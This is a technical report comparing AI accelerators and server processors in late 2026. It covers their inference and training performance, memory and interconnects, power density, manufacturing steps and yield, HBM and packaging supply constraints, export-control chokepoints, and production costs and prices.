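| Chip | Tokens per second, one user | Users at once | Tokens per second, all users |
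|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 48 | 15 (memory full) | 630 |
| Two H100s sharing the model | 96 | 137 (memory full) | 5,700 |
| B200 | 114 | 167 (memory full) | 7,450 |
| Rubin GPU | 274 | 332 (memory full) | 22,200 |
| Xeon 6980P, AMX | 11 | 167 | 715 |
| EPYC 9996 | 23 | 167 | 1,190 |

A server processor has enough memory for thousands of these conversations, but adding users beyond 167 would not let the EPYC generate more tokens per second. Its arithmetic is already the limit, since 167 trillion operations per second at 140 billion per token allows about 1,190 tokens per second. The Xeon has enough arithmetic for 3,700 tokens per second but too little bandwidth to use all of it. The B200 is 5 times as fast as the EPYC with one user and 6 times as fast with 167.

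A single H100 has lower total throughput than the EPYC, though the EPYC gives each user only 7 tokens per second. A second H100 raises the total ninefold because the two chips share one copy of the weights, which leaves far more memory for caches. An accelerator's memory capacity can matter as much as its speed if a fast link lets several chips work together.

Long conversations undo much of the gain from batching. At 100,000 tokens, each cache takes up 16 gigabytes, the B200 has room for six users, and its total output falls from 7,450 tokens per second to about 285. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* presents a method that reads only part of each cache. If the cache makes up a share *f* of the data read and the method reads a fraction *η* of the cache, the predicted speedup is 1 / (1 − *f* + *fη*). For the B200 with 167 users, *f* is 0.61, so reading a quarter of the cache would make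 it 1.8 times as fast. But of the three models in the paper's tests, the model with the smallest predicted speedup had the largest measured speedup. Bandwidth arithmetic is good for finding the maximum speed but less reliable for predicting which of two programs running below that maximum will be faster.

### Fast memory and large memory

The accelerators in the table get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. The short distance allows thousands of wires between memory and processor. Ordinary server memory sits on modules that plug into slots on the circuit board. It has far fewer wires and is slower, but an owner can add a lot of it.

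Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) describes a server with eight B300 accelerators and two Xeon processors. Each accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, for a total of 2.3 terabytes, while the two Xeons together can have up to 8 terabytes of ordinary memory. Using faster modules of ordinary memory lowers that limit to 4 terabytes.

An H100 can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds, while the EPYC would need about 2.4 seconds to read 4 terabytes. Read speed matters a great deal for running a language model, because each step requires reading all the weights. It hardly matters for the shoe shop's database, which looks up a few kilobytes per request and benefits from having every product in memory.

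Bandwidth doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of chip, though. Intel's upcoming D-series GPU, an accelerator for inference, uses LPDDR5X, a memory type that Techzine's *Intel is launching an enterprise GPU with 480 GB of smartphone RAM* describes as more common in smartphones. The GPU has 480 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes per second, according to Martin (2026), in *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements At OCP*. That is slightly less bandwidth than the EPYC 9996's, so with one user the 70-billion-weight model would run no faster on this accelerator than on the server processor. The accelerator's advantages are its arithmetic speed, up to 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and its room for large models on one card. Nvidia's server processor Vera also uses LPDDR5X and reaches 1.2 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's datasheet. A rule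 that defined accelerators by bandwidth alone would have trouble classifying all three chips.

### Links between chips

Training needs fast links because the chips have to synchronize the weights after every step. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model, processes different text, and computes its own gradients, which are numbers that indicate how to adjust each weight. The chips then average their gradients and apply the same adjustment to every copy. No chip can begin the next step until the averages arrive.

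Suppose eight H100s train a small model with 3 billion weights, and each chip processes 8,192 tokens per step. At six operations per weight per token, each chip performs 147 trillion operations per step, which takes 0.30 seconds at half its peak 16-bit speed. The gradients take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. In the usual method, each chip sends seven-eighths of that amount twice, once to add up the gradients and once to share the sums, or 10.5 gigabytes in all.

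| Link | Speed in each direction (GB/s) | Time to send 10.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, Rubin | 1,500 | 0.007 s |
| NVLink, B200 | 900 | 0.012 s |
| NVLink, H100 | 450 | 0.023 s |
| Two 400-gigabit Ethernet ports | 100 | 0.11 s |
| PCIe Gen5 | 64 | 0.16 s |
| One 200-gigabit Ethernet port | 25 | 0.42 s |

NVLink is Nvidia's link between its accelerators, PCIe is the standard connection for plugging cards into any server, and Ethernet is the ordinary network between servers. Exchanging gradients adds 8% to the H100s' step with NVLink and 55% with PCIe. Over the single Ethernet port, the chips would spend more time exchanging gradients than calculating them. Software can hide part of the delay by sending the first gradients while the chip is still working on the rest. The percentages would be the same for a larger model, because the arithmetic and the gradients both grow in proportion to the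 number of weights, but smaller for slower chips. An EPYC 9996 at half its peak would take 3.5 seconds for the same step, so the single Ethernet port would add only 12%.

A model too large for one chip also needs links between chips. If two chips each hold half of every layer, they have to combine their partial results many times for each token. Vultr, a cloud provider, calls NVLink's speed critical for this kind of splitting. The pair of H100s in the previous table would have to split the model this way.

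The shop, the clinic and the school have no gradients to exchange. If the shop gets busier, its owner can rent more instances that barely communicate with one another. Databases and storage need a good network, but an ordinary one is usually enough. The 200-gigabit figure in the table is the top port speed of a network adapter family that Intel launched alongside its Xeon 6+ processors. A port at that speed could send a two-megabyte web page 12,500 times a second.

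Weather models and other simulations are an exception, because they run on many processors that have to exchange results constantly. A fast network is therefore a sign that processors are working closely together, whether or not the work is AI. NVLink is also no longer exclusive to accelerators. The Vera CPU has a version that carries 1.8 terabytes per second, either to a Rubin GPU or to a second Vera.

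Link speeds are as easy to misread as arithmetic speeds. Nvidia lists 900 gigabytes per second for the H100's NVLink, counting both directions. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* also lists 900 gigabytes per second, but for one direction of a link that Nvidia lists at 1,800. Network speeds are usually given in gigabits, and eight gigabits make a gigabyte. A "400-gigabit" port therefore carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, one-ninth of the 450 that an H100's NVLink carries.

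### Power per chip and cooling

An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000. The Xeon 6980P is rated at 500 watts and the EPYC 9996 at 600 (AMD, 2026), so power per chip hardly distinguishes an H100 from a new server processor. But the H100 can do more work per watt. At 16 bits, its peak is 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt, against 0.5 trillion for the Xeon with AMX and 0.14 trillion for the EPYC.

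Power ratings need some care. AMD used a figure of 400 watts for its own 256-core chip when it compared how many AI agents different processors could run per watt, but 600 watts when it compared speed. A rating is also a maximum, so a chip can draw less. Vultr found that its B200s drew about 140 watts each when idle.

The accelerators account for only part of a server's power. Nvidia (2026) specifies about 14.3 kilowatts for the DGX B200, of which the eight accelerators draw 8 kilowatts. The rest goes to the two Xeon processors, memory, links, fans and losses in the power supply. Dividing the server's total by eight gives about 1.8 kilowatts per B200.

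All of this power turns into heat. Fans can remove it if the server is large enough to let plenty of air through, but liquid carries away much more heat in the same space. *Hardware for AI* (Smolaks, 2025), an analysis from the data-center research firm Uptime Institute, compares two versions of a server with eight B200s. The air-cooled one is 10 rack units high (about 44 centimeters) and draws up to 15 kilowatts. The liquid-cooled one is 4 units high and draws up to 12 kilowatts. Liquid cooling therefore suits dense racks, but accelerators don't require it. Supermicro sells an air-cooled server with eight B300s at 1,100 watts each. Liquid cooling also doesn't prove that a rack contains accelerators, because Nvidia's rack of Vera server processors is entirely liquid-cooled.

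### Power density as a sign of AI

In March 2025, unusually high power per rack was a reasonable sign for outsiders to use when looking for AI data centers. Smolaks estimated that dense AI hardware could need 5 to 20 times as much power per rack as typical business computing, and gave a figure of up to 132 kilowatts for Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 accelerators. Supercomputers for chemistry or weather could use the same facilities, but few exist.

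In October 2026, Intel showed racks that contain only server processors and reach the same power. According to Martin, some configurations fit more than 46,000 cores into 133.45 kilowatts. At 288 cores per processor, that is about 160 processors. Other makers have similar products:

| Rack | Main chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 | 72 accelerators | up to 132 kW |
| Intel Xeon 6+, October 2026 | about 160 server processors | 133 kW |
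| Intel Xeon 6+, June 2026 | 128 server processors | about 100 kW |
| Nvidia Vera CPU Rack | 256 server processors | up to 115 kW for the processors alone |
| AMD Helion | about 144 server processors | up to 86 kW for the processors alone |

The power figure for Intel's June rack is an estimate from Futurum Group's *Intel’s COMPUTEX Keynote Reframes an Iconic Company as a Silicon-to-Systems AI Lab*. The figures for Vera and Helion are the number of processors multiplied by their maximum power rating. Helion's processor count assumes that the 73,728 threads PCQuest reports come from EPYC 9996s. AMD now uses 100 kilowatts as the basis for comparing racks of server processors.

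An inspector who assumed every rack drawing more than 100 kilowatts held accelerators would be wrong about Intel's. The makers sell these racks mainly for running AI agents, so the inspector might still have found a company in the AI business.

The same threshold would miss many accelerators. Smolaks writes that many, if not most, of the GPUs that public clouds rent out sit in air-cooled servers distributed across ordinary halls. An owner could put one DGX B200 in each rack and stay at 14.3 kilowatts, about a tenth of the Intel rack's power. Ten thousand B200s would fill 1,250 racks and draw 18 megawatts. Spreading them out takes more floor space and longer cables, and it gives up the NVL72's ability to connect 72 accelerators on the same NVLink network, so a developer of the largest models has reason not to do it. These drawbacks matter much less for inference or moderate training runs.

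A site's total power limits how many accelerators it can hold, but the site may hold fewer, or none. Nvidia puts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data center. If the cooling were powered separately, the same 100 megawatts could supply about 750 of Intel's October racks, which would hold about 120,000 server processors and no accelerators.

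## How each kind of chip is made

AI accelerators and server processors share most production steps. Engineers design both with the same kinds of software, and factories print both with the same machines. The main differences are in memory and packaging, because most accelerators need stacks of HBM inside the package and most server processors don't. In late 2026 nearly every step is short of capacity, so production of the two kinds of chip competes for much of the capacity they share.

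### Design

Engineers start from requirements such as speed and power. They write a model of the circuit's logic, simulate it to find mistakes, and use design software to turn the model into a drawing of every layer of the chip. This work takes a year or longer for a leading accelerator, according to IAPS. Google deployed its second TPU 27 months after the first, and the next two at 15-month intervals.

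A server processor goes through the same stages, often at the same company. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all design both kinds of chip, and none of the four owns a chip factory. Intel also designs both but makes its Xeons in its own factories.

Engineers design each chip for one factory process, using rules and models that the factory supplies. Moving to another factory means redoing much of the work. The designer sends the factory the finished layout, which shows every circuit on the chip, so the factory has detailed evidence of what kind of chip it is making. A later section covers what the law requires the factory to do with that evidence.

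### Printing the circuits

The factory coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and projects ultraviolet light onto it through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. It develops the coating, etches away the material the pattern leaves exposed, and removes the rest of the coating. Hundreds of steps build the transistors first and then the metal wiring above them. The finest layers on leading chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

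A process node is a generation of factory technology, such as 5 nanometers or 3 nanometers. The number once referred to a length on the chip. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, explain that it no longer matches any physical dimension, and compare it to the "4G" and "5G" of phone networks. Transistor density is more informative. Grunewald and Phenicie give an estimate of 216 million transistors per square millimeter for N3E, a 3-nanometer process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The H100, which TSMC makes on an older process, averages 98 million.

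| Chip | Computing dies | Process | Area of each die | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | TSMC 4N (5 nm generation) | 814 mm² | 80 billion |
| B200 | 2 | TSMC 4NP (5 nm generation) | about 800 mm² | 208 billion |
| Rubin GPU | 2 | TSMC 3 nm | about 800 mm² | 336 billion |
| Xeon 6980P | 3 | Intel 3 | about 600 mm² | no reliable figure |
| EPYC 9996 | 8 | TSMC 2 nm | about 165 mm² | no reliable figure |

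The areas for the B200 and Rubin are approximate because Nvidia says only that their dies are close to the largest a lithography machine can print. The areas for the server processors are third-party estimates. The table leaves out the separate input and output dies that both server processors have.

Neither the process node nor the amount of silicon distinguishes accelerators from server processors. The EPYC is made on a newer node than any of the accelerators. Its eight computing dies total about 1,300 square millimeters and the Xeon's three about 1,800, both more than the H100's single die. TSMC's accounts don't separate the two kinds of chip either, because they put both in one category, high-performance computing. That category brought in 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on TSMC's October call with investors.

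### The reticle limit and yield

A lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimeters at a time, or 858 square millimeters. This maximum is called the reticle limit, after another word for photomask. The H100's die takes up 95% of that area, so Nvidia had to use a second die to add much more silicon to the B200. The limit may shrink, because the next generation of EUV machines, called High-NA, prints finer details but exposes half the area. 张 reports that TSMC plans to adopt these machines in 2030 and move to larger photomasks in 2031, which could restore the full area.

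Yield is the share of dies that work. Suppose defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of *D* per square centimeter. A die with area *A* then has *A* × *D* defects on average, and the probability that it has none is

**Y = e^(−*A* × *D*)**

Factories rarely publish their current defect densities, so the figure of 0.1 defects per square centimeter used here is an assumption. An accelerator die of 8 square centimeters has 0.8 defects on average, which gives a yield of e^(−0.8), or 45%. A processor chiplet (a small die that works with others in one package) of 0.7 square centimeters has 0.07 defects on average and a yield of 93%. The eight-core chiplets in AMD's previous EPYC generation are about that size.

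| Die | Area (cm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield at *D* = 0.1 | Good dies per wafer | Yield at *D* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerator die | 8 | 65 | 45% | 29 | 20% |
| Xeon 6980P computing die | 6 | 91 | 55% | 50 | 30% |
| EPYC 9996 chiplet | 1.65 | 377 | 85% | 319 | 72% |
| Previous EPYC chiplet | 0.7 | 930 | 93% | 867 | 87% |

The die counts assume a wafer 30 centimeters across and exclude incomplete dies at the edge. One wafer yields 607 square centimeters of working silicon when made into the smallest chiplets, but 232 when made into the large dies. On a new process with twice as many defects, the accelerator's yield falls by more than half, while the small chiplet's yield hardly changes.

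Chiplets raise the yield because the maker can test them before assembly. Eight chiplets of 0.7 square centimeters have the same total area as one die of 5.6 square centimeters, so eight chosen at random are as likely to contain a defect as the large die. But the maker discards only the 7% of chiplets that fail. Of the large dies, 43% would have at least one defect, and a single defect could waste the whole die.

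Nvidia still uses large dies because moving data between dies takes more power than moving it within one. This is a design choice, and AMD has instead built accelerators from small chiplets since the MI300X in 2023. Intel's computing dies are closer in size to Nvidia's than to AMD's.

Manufacturers can salvage many large dies that have defects by disabling the faulty parts and selling the rest. The H100's die has 144 SMs, the GPU's counterpart to CPU cores, but the SXM version uses only 132, so up to 12 can be faulty. If the SMs cover half of the die, the other half has 0.4 defects on average, and the probability that it has none is e^(−0.4), or 67%. The SM half also has 0.4 defects on average, but 12 spares are almost always enough to cover them. The yield therefore rises from 45% to about 67%, or from 29 to 43 dies per wafer.

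The true figure may be higher still, because the die also has spare cache and because real defects tend to cluster, leaving more dies free of defects than the formula predicts. Makers of server processors also disable faulty cores and sell the chips as cheaper models with fewer cores. This helps less when the dies are small. Under the same assumptions, it raises the yield of the 0.7-square-centimeter chiplet from 93% to 97%.

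### High-bandwidth memory

HBM consists of DRAM dies, the same basic type of memory that ordinary servers use. The memory maker etches vertical holes through each die and fills them with metal to form connections called through-silicon vias. The maker then bonds the dies into a stack, usually of eight or twelve, above a base die that exchanges data with the processor. For most ordinary server memory, the maker packages the DRAM dies without stacking them and solders the packages to a module.

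HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. This is partly because the vias take up space on each die, and partly because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 99% chance of surviving the stacking, only 89% of the stacks would work.

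In return, each stack has 1,024 data wires in the H100 and B200 and 2,048 in Rubin, while an ordinary memory channel has 64.

| Chip | Connections to memory | Data wires | Speed per wire (gigabits/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 HBM stacks | 5,120 | 5.2 | 3.35 |
| B200 | 8 HBM stacks | 8,192 | 7.8 | 8 |
| Rubin GPU | 8 HBM stacks | 16,384 | 9.4 | 19.2 |
| EPYC 9996 | 16 channels | 1,024 | 12.8 | 1.64 |

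Each of the EPYC's data wires carries data faster than any of the accelerators' do, but Rubin has 16 times as many. A circuit board has no room for 16,000 data wires between a processor and its memory, so the memory stacks have to sit next to the processor on a surface with much finer wiring.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all HBM. They also make about 90% of all DRAM, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026), so the ordinary memory in most servers comes from the same three companies.

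### Packaging and testing

The most common way to join HBM to a processor is TSMC's CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers, which are thin layers of fine wiring. It places processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on each interposer and connects them with thousands of tiny solder bumps. Then it cuts the wafer into units and mounts each unit on a substrate, a small board with coarser wiring that connects to the server's circuit board.

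The H100's package has one processor die and six HBM stacks. IAPS notes that the SXM version ships with only five enabled, while the NVL version uses all six. This is why the NVL has more memory. Enabling only five presumably lets Nvidia sell SXM packages in which one stack or its connections have failed.

TSMC can make interposers larger than the reticle limit by building them from several exposures or several pieces. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that the company was producing packages at five times the limit and planned to reach nine and eventually 14 times, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. Five times the limit is 43 square centimeters, so at most 16 such interposers fit on a round wafer, and fewer in practice because rectangles leave gaps at the edge. At 14 times the limit, at most five fit. TSMC is also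 developing a version called CoPoS that replaces the round wafer with a panel.

A server processor with its memory on modules doesn't need advanced packaging to reach that memory. AMD mounted the dies of its earlier EPYCs directly on an ordinary substrate. The newest server processors do use advanced packaging, but mainly to connect their own dies. Intel's Xeon 6 and 6+ use EMIB, which connects neighboring dies through small silicon bridges inside the substrate, according to *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026). AMD's Zen 6 generation of PC chips will use InFO, a cheaper TSMC method that the packaging company Amkor also offers under license, according to Centrum.cz's *TSMC zdraží pouzdření CoWoS o 20 %*. The EPYC 9996, which also has Zen 6 cores, may well use something similar.

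A few server processors have HBM too. Intel launched the Xeon Max in 2023 with 64 gigabytes of it, mainly for scientific simulation.

Manufacturers test dies before packaging, because one bad part can ruin a package full of good ones. After packaging, they test the complete chip again, including at extreme temperatures and voltages. Both kinds of chip go through this, but accelerators now take much longer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says Blackwell chips reportedly need three to four times as long as the H100's generation, and Rubin could need up to seven times as long. If testing were the slowest step, a factory with the same test machines could finish only one Rubin in the time it took to finish seven H100s.

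### Huawei's separate chain

Huawei designs accelerators called Ascend and server processors called Kunpeng. US export controls prevent it from using TSMC, and China can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Grunewald and Phenicie wrote in 2023 that the most advanced Chinese process was a 7-nanometer process that the manufacturer SMIC brought to volume production that year. TSMC had an equivalent in 2018. SMIC prints these chips with older lithography machines, which have to expose the finest layers several times. The extra steps take time and create more opportunities for defects.

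The US and several of its allies also restrict exports of HBM and processor dies. In September 2025 Huawei announced accelerators with its own HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips made up roughly 6% of AI accelerators in 2025. A shortage or a new control at TSMC would not directly affect this part of the supply. But the restrictions on EUV machines hold back Huawei's Kunpeng server processors as well as its Ascend accelerators, because both need the same factories.

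### What limits production in late 2026

The main bottleneck has changed several times. According to CNAS, packaging limited the supply of accelerators in 2023, and electricity for data centers was the most common limit on AI computing in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI thinks HBM may have been the tightest constraint on accelerator production by late 2025. In May 2026, CNAS said the tightest constraints were memory and logic wafers (the wafers for processors), and cited an assessment that CoWoS packaging was "tight but easing".

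Later reports show little sign that packaging is getting easier to obtain. In July, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of all three in September. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that demand still exceeded supply and that Nvidia was working to get more wafers, substrates and advanced packaging (IT Masters Mag, *Nvidia Q3 2027*).

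No single step explains all of this, but packaging can probably expand fastest. Estimates in Tom's Hardware's report put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Packaging machines take up to eight months to arrive. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a similar figure but describes it as market talk.

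A new factory for logic wafers takes two to four years to build. TSMC expects new 3-nanometer factories to begin production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona in the third quarter of that year. It expects two more, one in Taiwan and one in Japan, to follow in 2028. Meanwhile, it is converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production.

Memory will probably stay scarce the longest. Samsung has already allocated all of its 2027 output of HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Samsung expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and last through 2028, partly because the dies for the next HBM generations are larger. SK Hynix says the shortage will last until 2030, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026).

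Memory makers benefit when customers fear a shortage, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But customers are committing large sums. Fourteen have signed multiyear contracts for more than half of SK Hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Clubic's *Mauvaise nouvelle : la crise de la RAM va durer*. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and Tom's Hardware reports that multiyear memory contracts were the main reason. If Nvidia has now secured its memory, that might explain why Kress didn't list memory among the scarce parts.

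### How the two kinds compete

TSMC makes dies for both kinds of chip, and its customers want more of both. Wei told investors in October that AI agents were creating new demand for CPUs, on top of the demand for accelerators. At the defect density used above, one wafer could supply the computing dies for about 40 EPYC 9996s or, counting partly disabled dies, for about 21 accelerators with two large dies each. The actual trade-off is less direct because the EPYC needs 2-nanometer wafers and Rubin needs 3-nanometer ones, but both processes need EUV machines, factory space and engineers.

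Because Intel has its own factories, most Xeon production is outside this competition. But Intel still couldn't meet demand in the third quarter of 2026, when its data-center revenue rose 78% from a year earlier to $7.3 billion, according to Intel (2026). Martin reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave three reasons. The Intel 3 process, used to make the 6980P's computing dies, has had problems with yield and production time. The substrates for EMIB are scarce throughout the industry. And an explosion that killed two workers at a factory in Israel in October will reduce shipments of older server processors.

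Intel has responded by moving capacity from PC chips to server chips. At its Oregon site, it is cutting production of Panther Lake, a laptop processor made on its newer 18A process, to make room for more Intel 3 wafers, according to Business Today. The accelerator boom contributed to this indirectly. Data centers bought up memory, which raised memory prices and made PCs more expensive, so PC sales fell. That freed factory space for server processors, which were scarce because of demand from AI agents.

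The server-processor shortage doesn't affect every buyer equally. An executive at a company that builds systems with Intel's chips told Martin that he hadn't seen it among his business customers. He suspected that server makers such as Dell had reserved enough processors for them, while the largest cloud companies were trying to buy everything available.

Both kinds of chip also need substrates. Nvidia has signed agreements with the substrate makers Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, and Kinsus will expand its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). New capacity reserved for Nvidia does not ease Intel's shortage, and may worsen it if the makers have to divert materials or staff to it.

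AI accelerators and server processors compete for memory. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so Rubin's 288 gigabytes of HBM use as many wafers as 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. A server processor with 4 terabytes of ordinary memory therefore uses about as many memory wafers as four Rubins. Engadget reports Samsung's estimate that HBM could rise from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027. Unless total DRAM output grows enough to offset that rise, less will be left for ordinary servers, PCs and phones.

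### Which chokepoints are specific to accelerators

A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that a government or company could restrict production there. Most chokepoints in chipmaking affect both kinds of chip.

| Step | Main suppliers | Do server processors need it? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Yes |
| Advanced processor dies | TSMC, Intel | Yes |
| Ordinary DRAM | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | Yes |
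| Substrates | Ibiden, Unimicron, Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Yes |
| HBM | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | Rarely |
| Packaging that joins HBM to a processor | TSMC, with Intel, Amkor and SPIL | Rarely |

Cutting off a country's access to ASML's machines or TSMC's advanced wafers would limit its supply of accelerators, but also of the processors its websites and hospitals rely on. HBM and the packaging that joins it to a processor are far more specific to accelerators. A restriction on HBM would affect all three reference accelerators but not the EPYC 9996 or the Xeon 6980P, which contain none.

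HBM is probably a better target for a rule than advanced packaging. HBM stacks are separate products that three companies ship to packaging factories, so a regulator can define and track them. Packaging lines are harder to classify. Intel joins the dies of its Xeon server processors with EMIB and is preparing to produce a related version, EMIB-T, that competes with CoWoS for accelerators. A rule that covered all advanced packaging would therefore include new server processors. To exclude them, it would have to specify packages that contain HBM.

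Such a rule would still miss some accelerators, such as Intel's upcoming D-series GPU, which uses smartphone-type memory. The memory's low bandwidth makes the GPU poorly suited to training large models, but it could still run them for users. A shortage of HBM also gives other designers a reason to use this type of memory in their accelerators.

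## What each kind costs to make, buy and run

Nvidia's B200 costs an estimated $6,400 to make and sells for about $35,000. Owning one for four years costs about $61,000, including its share of a server and electricity. Over that time it can do 16-bit arithmetic for about 43 cents per 10¹⁸ operations. People often confuse these figures, but the cost per unit of work should matter most to a buyer with a job to do. By that measure, the B200 is much cheaper than any server processor for AI arithmetic but much more expensive for running a website.

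### Production cost

The estimate of $6,400 comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power parts, circuit board, final assembly and testing | about $500 (the remainder) | 8% |

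Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the dies work. With 65 dies on a wafer, as calculated earlier, that makes 39 good dies at $436 each, or $872 for the pair. The 192 gigabytes of memory cost about $15 each, or about $2,900 in total (Nvidia lists 180 gigabytes for the version used here). Packaging failures are expensive because the factory can't recover the parts. If 80% of packages work, the failures add $950 to the $3,800 of dies and memory in each good package. Epoch AI is unsure of this added cost and gives a range of $420 to $1,700.

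Memory has become the main expense. CSET's 2020 cost model put a 5-nanometer chip at $426, according to eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs*, with $238 for manufacturing, $108 for design, $80 for packaging and testing, and no item for memory. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of the four leading US designers' spending on accelerator components in early 2024 to 63% by late 2025, while processor dies stayed at 13 to 14%.

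At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, Nvidia's margin on a B200 would be 79 to 84%. Its company-wide margin is lower, about 73%, and Epoch AI notes that most Blackwell revenue comes from servers and racks, whose other parts probably have lower margins. The $6,400 production cost excludes research and development. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put spending on its modern GPU designs at more than $10 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's model, that would add roughly $2,000 to the cost of each chip.

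The estimate's memory price may be out of date, because memory has become scarcer. If HBM cost $30 per gigabyte instead of $15, the total would rise to about $10,000, and the margin at a selling price of $35,000 would still be 71%. Tom's Hardware reports an analyst's estimate that the H100 costs $3,100 to make, about a tenth of its price.

The cost of server processors has been studied less, so these figures are rough calculations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives $20,000 as its median price for a 3-nanometer wafer. The EPYC 9996 uses newer 2-nanometer wafers, which might cost $30,000. One wafer supplies the computing dies for about 40 of these processors, so each set would cost $750. A set for the Xeon 6980P would cost about $1,200, assuming $20,000 per wafer and about 17 sets per wafer. Neither figure includes the input and output dies, packaging or testing.

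If those bring the cost of making either processor to $2,000, the margin at list price would be about 86%, slightly higher than Nvidia's on the B200. Large customers pay less than list price, and Intel's yield problems may make its dies more expensive than assumed here, so the real margins are probably well below 86%. Still, a large markup over production cost does not by itself distinguish accelerators from server processors. A clearer difference is that the price of an accelerator includes its memory, while the buyer of a server processor pays for memory separately.

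### Prices in late 2026

Nvidia mostly sells its accelerators inside larger systems, so a price for a single chip is always approximate. Huang gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for Blackwell, but later clarified that it would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip. According to Epoch AI, the H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reported that a new one still cost $31,000 in August 2026, although two newer generations had followed it. That price is for a card, and the SXM version compared here may cost more.

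AMD and Intel publish list prices. AMD charges $14,904 for the EPYC 9996 in orders of a thousand. Intel's list price for the Xeon 6980P is $13,955, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs*. That is 12% more than in 2025 but 22% less than at its launch in 2024. AMD also sells much smaller server processors, including one with 64 cores for $7,123 and one with 24 cores for $2,501.

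Most reports from 2026 describe rising prices, though they disagree about how much:

- Server processors in general rose 10 to 20% after March, according to TechSpot's *CPU prices jump 20% since March*.
- AMD reportedly planned two increases during the year, totaling 16 to 17%, according to the market research firm TrendForce.
- Chinese customers reportedly faced increases of more than 40%, as James (2026), in *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers*, wrote in July.
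- Intel was preparing a further 10% increase on unspecified processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reportedly set to hike CPU prices by 10%*.

Memory prices have risen much faster. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, according to CNAS. This can affect an ordinary server more than an AI server, because memory makes up a larger share of the ordinary server's cost. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that manufacturers raised AI server prices by up to 45% months after customers had signed contracts, while the cost of server-processor machines with a lot of memory tripled. If ordinary memory cost $15 per gigabyte, the same as Epoch AI's figure for HBM, 4 terabytes would cost $60,000, four times the price of the EPYC processor it would serve.

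### Price per unit of speed

Dividing each price by the peak throughput and memory bandwidth from earlier sections gives the following:

| Chip | Price | Dollars per trillion 16-bit operations/s | Dollars per GB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $31,000 | 31 | 9.3 |
| B200 | $35,000 (middle of range) | 16 | 4.4 |
| Xeon 6980P, AMX | $13,955 | 53 | 18 |
| Xeon 6980P, AVX-512 only | $13,955 | 423 | 18 |
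| EPYC 9996 | $14,904 | 177 | 9.1 |

Rubin is missing because it has no reliable public price per chip. Intel lists the Xeon's base clock as 2.0 gigahertz, the same speed assumed for its peak throughput.

The Xeon and the EPYC cost about the same, but the Xeon's matrix units (AMX) bring its cost per operation to less than a third of the EPYC's. A B200 still costs less than a third as much per operation as the Xeon, and one-eleventh as much as the EPYC.

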